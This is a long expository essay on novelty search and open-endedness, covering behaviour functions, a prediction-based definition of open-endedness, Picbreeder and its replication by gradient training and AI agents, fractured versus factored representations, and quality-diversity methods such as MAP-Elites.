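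A program can choose candidates uniformly at random, but it normally cannot do the same with behaviours, because it has no information about which candidates produce which behaviours. When the candidates are 20-bit strings and the behaviour is the number of ones, about 88% of random candidates have between 7 and 13 ones, and only one in a million has 20. If the program could draw the number of ones uniformly, 20 would come up once in 21 draws. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) reports a similar problem in reservoir computers, which process signals with a network or physical material whose internal connections stay fixed. Randomly sampled network settings left large areas of the behaviour space empty, and covering the space evenly became harder as the networks grew. Novelty search covered it more evenly and reached further with the same number of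 evaluations.

The uniform-sampling result depends on conditions that a real search may not meet. The space must have limits, or the search can keep moving outwards, as it did when Lehman and Stanley opened their maze. The measure of distance must also suit the space. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) shows that when the possible behaviours form a spiral, straight-line distance cuts across the coils, so behaviours near the centre look crowded even when they are far apart along the curve. Mutations can add a second bias, because the same small change to a candidate moves it further on the outer coils than on the inner ones.

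Salehi and colleagues ran novelty search on the spiral without an archive, 20 times for each combination of distance measure and mutation. It covered the whole spiral only when they measured distance along the curve and removed the bias from mutation. An unlimited archive corrected both biases. The search first moved outwards, then came back towards the centre as the outer coils filled up, and its swings became smaller with time. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to bring it back, and it succeeded consistently only with more than 1,000. Lehman and Stanley had capped their archive at 250 in the hard maze without hurting performance, so the size needed depends on the problem.

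The method also assumes that small changes to a candidate usually lead to small changes in behaviour. Otherwise, copying a novel candidate is no more likely to produce something new than copying any other. On the bit strings, one flip changes the number of ones by exactly one. In *Selection-Expansion*, Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2021) found that this smoothness matters a great deal and is usually absent when neural networks control robots. Without it, performance depends heavily on details such as which candidates the program discards.

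Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, object that a method with a memory ought to beat uniform random sampling. They have a point, since random draws would take about 77 tries on average to produce all 21 possible numbers of ones, whereas a method that could avoid repeats would need only 21. They worry more about how quickly the number of possible behaviours grows as features are added. If each feature can take 50 values, two features give 2,500 combinations and six give more than 15 billion. Sometimes far fewer combinations can actually occur, which would help explain why Lehman and Stanley's 400-number description of a robot's route hurt the search so little. Positions along one route are not independent, so robots can produce only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

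Besides producing even coverage, novelty search favours candidates with varied offspring, as Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*. It does so even after the search has reached the limits of the space. They measured this by producing thousands of extra offspring from each candidate and recording how much of the behaviour space the offspring reached, and how evenly. Novelty search did better on these measures than selection for fitness or random selection in all three test problems: a simple mathematical function, a version of the hard maze, and a robot arm that pushed a ball.

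Doncieux and colleagues also tried rewarding behaviours for lying outside the area already explored. This pushed candidates to the edges, where those with less varied offspring did best because their offspring stayed there. Novelty search keeps changing which behaviours it rewards, so a family of candidates survives by repeatedly producing offspring that behave very differently from their parents. To check this explanation, they restarted the population at random partway through and froze the set of earlier behaviours used for comparison. Offspring then remained much less varied, whereas their variety recovered quickly when the set kept changing.

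Varied offspring are valuable when no one knows which discovery will be needed next. But other researchers have found that in some tasks, including two-legged walking and a maze with narrow corridors, offspring vary less under novelty search than under selection for fitness. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that good solutions to these tasks are fragile, so most of their mutated offspring fail, and novelty search discards a useful parent before it can produce successful offspring.

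### What no-free-lunch theorems leave open

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. This seems at first to rule out any general advantage for novelty search. Under this averaging, the scores already observed carry no information about the rest. For example, if the candidates are 20-bit strings, the best one is equally likely to be any of them, and any method that never repeats a string will need about 524,000 tries on average to find it.

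The theorems count only distinct candidates, but almost all of the 10²⁶ tries on the trap are repeats. A search that never repeated a candidate would need at most 1,048,576 tries. The trap is an unusual problem, and a small change to it reverses the comparison. If fitness simply counts the ones, every gain in fitness is a step towards the goal, and following the score from all zeros takes at most 196 tries, by the same sum as before.

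| Method | Tries when fitness counts zeros but all ones is best | Tries when fitness counts ones |
|---|---|---|
| Follow fitness from all zeros | About 10²⁶ | At most about 196 |
| Keep one string per number of ones, pick parents at random | At most about 4,100 | At most about 4,100 |
| Guess whole strings at random | About 1 million | About 1 million |

Ignoring the score takes up to about 20 times as many tries on the easy problem, but it avoids disaster on the trap. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often real problems resemble traps. No theorem about all possible problems can settle that, because almost all of those problems assign scores with no pattern, while engineers and scientists work on problems where similar solutions often have similar results. The theorems therefore rule out the claim that novelty search is better in general, but they leave open whether it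 is better for ambitious real-world problems.

Novelty search does well when the goal is about as likely to lie in one part of the behaviour space as in another. If the target is a number of ones chosen at random from 0 to 20, guessing strings at random takes about 105,000 tries on average, mostly because of the two extreme targets. The archive search needs at most about 4,100 tries for any of these targets. But if the target is a string chosen at random, it will usually have about ten ones, so a method that favours rare numbers of ones will spend much of its time searching in the wrong places.

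### Is the behaviour function a hidden objective?

Novelty search depends so much on the behaviour function that critics can argue it only hides the objective there. Kistemaker and Whiteson come close to this view. They point out that a good behaviour function has to reflect the fitness of a candidate's descendants, so a method meant to work independently of fitness relies on knowledge related to fitness. They add that finding a good behaviour function may in general be as hard as solving the original problem. Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, complain that the results depend on the designer's beliefs, which makes it hard to judge the algorithm apart from the person using it. They quote Lehman and Stanley's own advice that the measure of novelty, "like the fitness function", must suit the problem.

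Novelty search also has aims. Wiegand, in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, finds that the aims of a simplified version are to spread out across the space and keep its archive efficiently packed. Bowman and Grindrod call such aims "meta-objectives" and ask how anyone chose the space to search. But these aims concern coverage and do not favour one region over another, so the search would be the same wherever the target was.

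The bit strings make the same test exact. If the best string had seven ones instead of 20, the archive search with random parents would run in exactly the same way and would find a string with seven ones in at most about 4,100 tries, though it might not be the right string. An objective function that rewards ones would have to change. Weise and colleagues' method passes an even stricter test. It behaves identically if someone reverses or encrypts all the fitness values, as long as different values stay different. It uses whether two candidates' scores differ, but not which score is better. The behaviour function therefore supplies knowledge of what matters, but not of which direction to go.

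Telling a search what matters, without telling it which direction is better, can still supply most of the information needed to find the goal. On the trap, identifying one string out of a million takes 20 yes-or-no questions, while identifying one number of ones out of 21 takes about four or five. The designer supplied the rest of the information by choosing to count ones. A behaviour description can also indicate direction without anyone noticing, as in the charging-station task, where the most successful description used the same quantities as the fitness function.

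Raisbeck and colleagues discuss ways to depend less on the designer. One is to describe a robot by how it responds to a fixed list of situations, whatever the task. This is far more general but loses the selective merging that made the 20-bit search fast, since two controllers that differ only in situations they never encounter would count as different. Someone also still has to choose the list.

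The objection therefore limits the argument against goals without refuting it. Novelty search can work without a reliable measure of progress if somebody knows which differences are important, as the designer of a maze usually does. Somebody hoping for an unknown breakthrough may have neither the measure nor this knowledge, and then these results give no reason to expect novelty search to succeed. Stanley and Lehman rely on people's sense of what is interesting to fill this gap, but whether that sense picks out good stepping stones depends on people and can't be settled mathematically.

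### A definition based on prediction

Novelty search compares new finds by distance. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict, which avoids the need for a fixed space of behaviours. The system produces a series of things, such as designs, proofs or game strategies. After seeing the first *t* of them, the observer predicts a later one, number *T*. Let L(t, T) be the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

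- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

With a fixed history, some later item is always harder to predict. Any given item becomes easier to predict as the history grows. An error equal to *T* − *t*, where *T* is the item's position and *t* is the number of items seen, would meet both conditions. After 10 items, the error is 2 for item 12 and 10 for item 20. After 15 items, the error for item 20 falls to 5. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a student who finds a laboratory's later papers more surprising but understands each one better after reading those before it.

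Television noise does not meet this definition, although a simple test for difference might count it as endlessly new because it never repeats exactly. The observer soon learns the probabilities behind the noise, and after that, later screens are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Constantly switching between unrelated channels may keep surprising the observer, but it fails the learnability condition because earlier channels don't help predict later ones.

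A game-playing program can fail to be open-ended for a different reason, which is that it shows an observer nothing new. During training, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and taught them to play better, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for those players. It would not be open-ended for an oracle that already knew perfect play and judged each version only by how often it beat the oracle, because the oracle would find nothing new in any version. If training reached perfect play and then produced the same strategy forever, it would stop being open-ended for everyone.

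Novelty search itself can fail in this way. If it settles into uniform sampling of a limited behaviour space, an observer who sees only the behaviours eventually sees something like television noise. The 20-bit archive runs out of new behaviours even sooner, after 21 entries. To keep producing novelty, a system needs a behaviour space that grows or an observer who learns to notice new features in its output.

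Hughes and colleagues accept that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. For example, a series of aircraft designs is too complicated for a mouse to learn from, but both novel and learnable for an engineering student. An alien who knows far more about aircraft would understand the designs and find none of them new. Because nobody can check a system's whole future, they also allow it to be open-ended up to some time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, which kept showing new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

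The observer must also decide which features to predict. A student who reads a laboratory's papers for their results will ignore the fonts, while one who studied only the fonts might judge the laboratory very differently. The definition doesn't specify which features to use, much as novelty search doesn't specify the behaviour function. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers, partly for safety, because a system can become too complicated for people to learn from while a more capable observer still finds it open-ended.

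## Picbreeder: pictures found without being sought

Picbreeder is a website where visitors breed pictures, and human taste takes the place of a novelty score. The pictures they bred still exist, so researchers have set some of them as targets to test whether a deliberate search can reach them.

### How the website worked

A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and could choose more than one as parents of the next 15. Anyone could branch from a published picture, so the search continued after individual sessions ended. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*. They had records of 9,758 pictures that people published before the site closed around 2016. Half of the human sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, and the longest lasted 765.

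Each picture comes from its own small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network. For each point in the picture, the network takes the horizontal position *x*, the vertical position *y* and the distance *d* from the centre, and outputs a shade of grey or a colour.

Each unit in the network applies a simple function, such as a sine wave, which repeats, or a Gaussian, which is a symmetric bell curve. A unit that computes the Gaussian of *x* gives the same output at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Any unit that takes its input only from that unit also gives the same output on the left and right, so a single change can alter both halves of a picture together. The first networks have one hidden unit and five connections, and NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, gradually adds more.

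### The ancestors of the skull

One of the site's best-known pictures is a skull, which took 74 generations to breed. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) traces it back through pictures that look like a crescent, a donut and a dish. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports that left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36. Something like a face, with eyes and a mouth, came next, and then the skull.

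Woolley and Stanley conclude that people chose the early pictures for their own appeal. That is very likely true of the crescent, since nobody would pick it as a step towards a skull, but it is less certain for the last few steps. A lineage shows which pictures people chose but not why, and someone looking at a face with hollow eyes may well have started aiming for a skull.

The figure of 74 generations also understates the effort the search took. At 15 pictures a generation, the people on this line saw about 1,100 pictures, but that count leaves out every line that led somewhere else. Human sessions averaged 22 generations, so the 9,758 published pictures imply that visitors looked at roughly 3.2 million over the life of the site. That effort also produced thousands of other pictures, but nobody could have known in advance which 1,100 to look at.

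### Trying to reach the same pictures again

Woolley and Stanley chose six published pictures and made each one the target of a new search. They used the same software and the same kind of network, but a fitness function replaced the visitor. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed up to 30,000 generations, so a single run could try 4.5 million pictures. They ran each search 20 times.

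The fitness function compared the brightness of each point in a 128 × 128 grid, and the change in brightness between neighbouring points. If *c* is one of these values in the candidate and *t* is the matching value in the target, the error is

1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

Fitness is 1 minus the square of the average error, and a run succeeded if its fitness passed 0.75. Woolley and Stanley checked by eye that pictures above this threshold were reasonable copies. In the table, the numbers in brackets are for the original pictures, and the others are averages over successful runs.

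| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations | Functions in the network | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 (1) | 19.5 (6) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 (12) | 20.3 (7) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 (12) | 18 (10) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | none (5) | none (9) | none (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | none (90) | none (25) | none (75) |
| Skull | 0 | none (74) | none (23) | none (57) |

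Even the successful new networks were larger than the originals. Woolley and Stanley describe those for the two simplest pictures as having two to four times more structure. The one successful Eye network was about 1.6 times as large, counting functions and connections together. They attribute this to the search for resemblance, which rewards small local repairs. Each repair adds a little structure, until the network is a patchwork that produces the right picture inefficiently.

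They also argue that a score becomes a worse guide to the useful stepping stones as targets become more ambitious. The table supports this only loosely. The Warp took five generations to find, and its network is smaller than the Eye's, yet no run matched it. Neither the length of the original search nor the size of the network predicts which targets the runs will fail to match.

In the ten failed runs for the skull that Woolley and Stanley show, the networks ended with 22 to 29 connections, compared with 57 in the original. The search may have got stuck because larger networks did not immediately score better, which would fit their argument. Or the settings may have discouraged growth in a way that human visitors did not, though Woolley and Stanley report similar results when they varied some settings moderately, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

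### How much the failures prove

One objection is that comparing pictures point by point is a poor way to recognise a skull, since a good skull shifted to one side would score badly. The formula also rewards correcting small errors more than reducing large ones by the same amount. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, cutting an error from 0.1 to 0 lowers the error term about seven times as much as cutting one from 0.5 to 0.4. This may have encouraged the patchwork that Woolley and Stanley found.

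They tested the score by giving the search the correct wiring for the Simple picture and leaving it only five connection strengths to adjust. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, so the score can guide a search in an easy case. Their main reply is that a better measure of resemblance would make the search worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and a more accurate measure would give them even lower scores.

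This is a good argument against scoring pictures by their resemblance to the finished product, but experimenters can use a target in other ways. The skull picture is visibly nearly symmetrical, so they could reward symmetry first and detail later. As with the map of the maze, the experimenters knew something useful about the goal and left it out of their score.

Another problem is that Woolley and Stanley chose targets that Picbreeder had already produced. This guarantees that the networks can draw them, but it also makes each target one outcome of a long series of chance events. Choosing one picture out of 15 in each of 74 generations allows about 10⁸⁷ different sequences of choices, even before counting the random changes, so there is little reason to expect a second search to end at the same skull, with or without a goal.

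Woolley and Stanley largely accept this. They call breeding the skull again from scratch "virtually impossible" even for a person, and suggest judging Picbreeder by its steady supply of interesting pictures instead. That standard is sensible, but their experiment did not apply it equally, since the automated search had to reproduce one particular picture while visitors could stop at anything they liked. If both had needed to produce the Crescent, the automated search might easily have won, since it succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Woolley and Stanley also did not run an automated search without a target for comparison, although Lehman and Stanley had done so in the mazes.

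Human taste is the other big difference. People recognise faces in vague shapes and tend to like symmetry, so replacing them with a pixel score removes a great deal of visual knowledge as well as adding a goal. A cleaner test would compare pictures bred by people asked to produce a skull with pictures bred by people choosing freely. Woolley and Stanley report that visitors who arrived with a particular picture in mind often found the site frustrating, while beginners who chose freely often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. This experience with the site supports their view, but it isn't a controlled comparison.

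### Other ways to reach a target picture

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) used the same targets but searched with quality diversity, which keeps the best candidate found for each of many kinds. Their paper, *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, reports that this method "far outperforms" objective-based search at matching pictures that users had bred. A target therefore hinders the search less when the search also keeps candidates that differ from the current best. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) notes that few studies had compared quality diversity with methods that pursue several objectives, so it is less clear that quality diversity is the best way to keep such candidates.

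Ordinary gradient training went further and reproduced the skull itself. This method calculates which small change to each connection in a network would reduce the error, then adjusts all the connections at once. Kumar and colleagues used it to minimise the squared difference from the target at every point, which is about as direct as an objective can be. After 100,000 steps, the network's skull looked the same as the original. The method also reproduced the butterfly and an apple.

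When Kumar and colleagues kept the skull network's original wiring and reset its connection strengths, all three training runs got stuck. Training succeeded after they converted the network into regular layers with many more possible connections. The converted network could still perform exactly the same calculation as the original, so some of its design came from the Picbreeder find. But they got similar results with a standard layered network that used only one common type of function.

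So the skull can be reached by aiming at it. Resemblance to the target misled an evolutionary algorithm that changed a small network in small steps, but a similar score worked well for gradient training in a larger network. Whether a score is deceptive depends partly on which changes the search can make.

Part of Stanley and Lehman's argument still holds. The training needed the correct shade for every point of the skull, and nobody could have supplied those shades before someone bred the picture. Copying a known answer is much easier than finding one, and most ambitious research has no answer to copy.

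### The same picture with a different structure

Kumar and colleagues were more interested in how the trained network drew the skull than in whether training could copy it. They could display each unit's output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units handled the overall shape and features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were an irregular patchwork, and their two halves did not become symmetrical until the final layer.

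Kumar and colleagues then varied one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder skull network, one connection opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the apple network, a single connection swung the stem from side to side. Varying connections in the trained networks mostly distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They chose the most favorable examples for both kinds of network and published the complete set so that others could check.

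They call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that ought to be independent affect one another. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each regularity once and can vary separate features independently. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce the fractured kind, and that this may limit how well large AI models generalise, create and keep learning.

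The evidence is much weaker for large models than for the skull. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, and the researchers allow that it may have learned a single method of addition or may have the same flaw but handle more cases correctly. If both the error and its disappearance fit the hypothesis, tests of a model's answers cannot show whether it is true. Studies of the mechanisms inside models are more useful, and some that they cite found language models doing arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb.

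Kumar and colleagues say that gradient training need not always produce fractured networks, and they do not argue that Picbreeder's method is better in general. The Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, which may have helped. As evidence that the lack of a goal matters more than the algorithm, they cite Woolley and Stanley's oversized networks, which the same algorithm produced when given a target. This evidence is thin because it covers only two very simple pictures and a single successful Eye, and because a network can be large without being disorganised.

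### Tests of the hypothesis since 2025

An outside group has since found that gradient training can produce more orderly networks under the right conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained its connection strengths. With suitable settings, some units became symmetrical. They also started from a dense network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 connections to 343 and made the remaining units more regular. The benefit peaked at a different number of layers for each picture and fell quickly with more or fewer layers.

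Do and colleagues score a network by the share of its connections that can change slightly while an AI model still recognises the picture as, say, a skull. Their method scored above zero on all three pictures, while three standard methods of thinning out a network scored zero. The score is imperfect because a connection that hardly affects the picture would also count. Still, they trained towards a fixed target and obtained some of the order that Kumar and colleagues had associated with open-ended search.

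Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the objective. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activity, and penalised the first when that activity was hard to compress. Some butterfly networks trained this way had clearly more symmetrical units, though the results varied with the random starting point and the settings. The team, which includes Lehman and Stanley, now suggests that open-ended search may not be necessary for a good internal structure. Their penalty is an extra objective, so the problem may be training for the picture alone rather than having an objective at all.

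Sheppard and colleagues also found the penalty useful outside pictures. They trained a small language-model-style network on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. Such networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. A standard method took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems, and adding the fastest version of the penalty cut the median to 8,000.

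Orderly structure may also help a network keep what it has learned. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a picture, such as opening the skull's mouth, and then to change it back. After 30 rounds, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture. Picbreeder networks showed less damage than gradient-trained ones in all four tasks where the change suited their structure. Painting an X on one side of the skull caused severe damage in every network.

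Lehman and Stanley made the four favourable changes by adjusting single connections in the Picbreeder networks, which gave those networks an advantage. To check whether this mattered, they used an image-editing model to draw a skull with a smaller nose and another with a differently opened mouth. The Picbreeder network still forgot less, although some other edited targets worked less well. This is the best evidence so far that the difference in structure has consequences, but it comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture.

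### AI agents in place of visitors

Earle and colleagues asked whether Picbreeder would work without people. They rebuilt the system and let vision-language models, which interpret both pictures and text, make the choices. The main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, an agent saw a sample of up to 100 published pictures and either branched from one or started from scratch. It then chose parents for 20 generations and published one picture with a title. Agents could at first stop when they liked, but they published too quickly and often submitted near-copies. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and Earle and colleagues repeated each setting six times.

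They used four measures. Object match measures how closely the best picture for each of 1,824 names of everyday things fits that name. Visual variety measures how widely the pictures spread out in a model's space of visual similarity, and caption variety does the same for one-sentence descriptions written by an AI. Tree balance is higher when branching is spread more evenly among the published pictures.

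| Who made the choices | Object match | Visual variety | Caption variety | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Agents with the default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents, a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Agents with no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
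| Agents that remember ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Agents that remember the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

With the default settings, the agents' pictures resembled familiar objects nearly as well as people's did, but were hardly more varied than pictures bred by random selection. The agents kept branching from the same favourites and filled the collection with dozens of near-identical forms. Human lines of descent made bigger jumps between subjects. One human-bred car descended from a face, an eye and a frog, while an agent-bred car descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

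Replacing a quarter of the agents' selection steps with random actions increased variety without reducing object match, but replacing all of them made the pictures less recognisable. By default, an agent remembered one previous step. With no memory, agents often published duplicates, and with ten steps they became fixated, in several runs on soda cans seen from above. Variety recovered when agents remembered the whole session, but Earle and colleagues had also told these agents to explain how each publication was new, so the longer memory may not have caused the recovery.

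They gave the same model different personality descriptions to imitate a crowd. One agent, told to look for the colour of terracotta, published a long series of plain reddish squares. Ten personalities made little difference to the variety of pictures, but 100 or 1,000 increased it, perhaps because agents more often had to build on pictures that did not suit their own tastes. This fits Stanley and Lehman's view that people with different interests should build on one another's discoveries.

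However, the score of 0.734 for caption variety does not show that 1,000 personalities did better than people. Between 10% and 20% of those collections consisted of noisy patterns with no clear subject, which an AI can describe in many different ways. The difference from the human score is also smaller than the uncertainty in the agents' average. Using a newer model did not fix the lack of variety, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom-like shapes.

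The experiment is also a less direct test of search without a goal than it appears. Earle and colleagues describe the agents as having no explicit objectives, but the instructions gave every agent the goal of evolving "images that resemble familiar real-world objects". This goal is broad and doesn't specify a target picture, but object match measures success at it. Visitors to the original site had their own aims or none, so the agents' lack of variety may come partly from the instructions and not only from the models.

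Earle and colleagues also examined a skull that the agents had bred. Changing its connections altered the picture fairly smoothly and usually left something like a skull, unlike changes to Kumar and colleagues' trained network. But they found no connection that cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye. Human taste may have produced those controls in the skull that people bred, while growth from a small network may explain much of the remaining order. Woolley and Stanley's runs also started from small networks, so testing their copies of the Crescent connection by connection would help separate the effect of growth from that of a target.

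## Search with many goals instead of one

Picbreeder had no target picture, but each picture survived because somebody liked it, and its visitors liked different things. A program can imitate this by pursuing many goals at once. Lehman and Stanley moved in this direction in 2011 by adding a measure of quality to novelty search. This helped bring objectives back in a different role, even though Stanley is one of their leading critics. Researchers now call such methods quality diversity, and Gaier and colleagues used one on the Picbreeder targets. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) calls quality the "missing ingredient" in pure novelty search, since a user who drops the objective can no longer specify in advance what counts as good.

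### Competing only with similar candidates

In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, every candidate competes with every other on one score. If all animals competed on speed, bacteria would lose to bears, even if they were fast for bacteria. Lehman and Stanley's 2011 method therefore compares each candidate's performance only with that of the candidates that behave most like it. It also rewards novelty.

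Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, turned this idea into a simpler method called MAP-Elites. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features, and divides each feature into bands. The combinations of bands form a grid.
2. The program generates some random candidates, puts each in the cell that matches its features, and keeps only the best one in each cell.
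3. It picks a filled cell at random, copies the candidate there with random changes, and measures the copy's features and performance.
4. It keeps the copy if the matching cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the current occupant. Then it returns to step 3.

In an invented example, the candidates are robot designs, the features are height and weight, and performance is speed in centimetres per second. The table shows each cell's starting speed and any later change.

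| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5, then 6 | 3, then 4 | empty |
| Tall | 2 | empty, then 1 | 1 |

The program first copies the tall, light robot and gets a tall, medium one with a speed of 1. The copy is slow, but it stays because its cell is empty. A copy of this slow robot is short, with a speed of 4, and replaces the short, medium robot. A copy of that one is short and light, with a speed of 6, the fastest so far. An algorithm that kept only the fastest robots would probably have thrown away the ancestor with a speed of 1.

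Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to detect whether a pattern appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel display. The grid sorted networks by their connection cost and by how far they divided into separate modules. Performance was the percentage of correct answers across all 256 possible displays. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, as expected. Its best network also performed better, even though the ordinary algorithm searched only for performance.

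The comparison is somewhat biased towards MAP-Elites because the ordinary algorithm had no way to keep its population varied. Mouret and Clune also posted the work as a preliminary draft and planned to repeat the experiments. The ancestry of the networks suggests why the method worked. Most good networks had parents in the same region of the grid, but over many generations their lineages had often passed through very different regions.

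### When a find for one goal serves another

Researchers call it goal switching when the offspring of the best candidate for one goal becomes the best candidate for another. The clearest example is the Innovation Engine, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune built to evolve pictures without human visitors. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) describes how the engine used an image classifier. Each class label, such as the name of an animal or object, defined a cell, and the classifier's confidence in that label was the performance score.

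The program checked every new picture against all the classes, so a variation on the best picture for one class could become the best for another. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) write in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that the search often had to pass through seemingly unrelated classes to reach a good picture for a given class.

Searching for many goals at once helps partly because a find made for one goal can be used for another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches that each worked on one cell. The goals were the same, but the separate searches could not exchange finds. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) reports a similar pattern with 14 scores for pictures. Its method stores the best pictures for different subsets of the scores, and its success depended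 on parents stored for one subset producing offspring that were stored for another.

These results support part of Stanley and Lehman's argument, since aiming only at one goal worked less well than also working on others. But at every step, an objective function still decided which candidates survived.

### A map of gaits for a damaged robot

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage that nobody had specified in advance. The features were the share of time each leg spent touching the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. Performance was walking speed. The search ran in a simulator with an undamaged robot and filled about 13,000 cells, each with a different gait. According to Clune's 2019 slides, each map took 40 million simulated attempts.

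When the real robot slows down, it tries the most promising gait on the map and measures its speed. It then revises its predictions for that gait and for similar ones, and tries again. It stops when a gait's measured speed is more than 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait. The table compares the median speed after this process with that of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

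| Condition | Standard gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically took about a minute and eight trials to adapt. The search had kept gaits that hardly used a particular leg because each was the fastest of its kind, so they were available when that leg failed. A search for the single fastest gait would not have selected for them.

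The robot recovered about as well when Cully and colleagues replaced the six features with six drawn at random from a list of 63. This is some evidence that such methods don't need a carefully chosen behaviour function, although the researchers had written the list. But the result does not support abandoning goals, because the robot used speed both to build the map and to choose from it.

### When the grid describes the wrong thing

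Pugh and colleagues found that the choice of behaviour function mattered much more in difficult mazes. They built two large mazes with four routes to the exit and several dead ends, and ran each method 20 times per maze, with a million evaluations per run. Some methods described a robot by where it stopped. Others described it by which of four directions it faced most often in each fifth of its attempt, giving 4⁵, or 1,024, possible behaviours.

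Methods that described a robot's behaviour only by the direction it faced, including novelty search, all made significantly less progress through the mazes than a plain search by distance to the exit, even though that distance is a misleading objective. Only one of them got through the harder maze, in 2 of 20 runs. A robot can face every possible sequence of directions without getting near the exit, so trying them all does little to solve the maze. Methods that used the place where the robot stopped all did significantly better than the search by distance.

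Local competition can also mislead a search. In an easier maze, three of the 20 MAP-Elites runs that used direction filled all 1,024 cells, but many of those cells held robots that drove around inside the main trap. The quality score was again the straight-line distance to the exit. Pugh and colleagues calculated the path-length score that earlier maze experiments had lacked, but they used it only to grade the results, not to guide a search.

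Their remedy is to use both descriptions at once. One method rewarded both new stopping places and new sequences of directions, and compared quality among robots with similar directions. It was consistently among the best at collecting varied, successful robots. This approach still requires a description related to success. Pugh and colleagues suggest testing a description by running novelty search with it alone and checking whether that beats searching for the objective. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports that in robotics, choosing the success test, the score and the behaviour function still takes expert knowledge.

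### A proof that keeping more kinds can help

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) mathematically compares MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that always discards its worst candidate. Both algorithms start with the same number of random candidates and change candidates in the same way. One of the problems used in the comparison is to choose a limited number of points that touch as many lines as possible.

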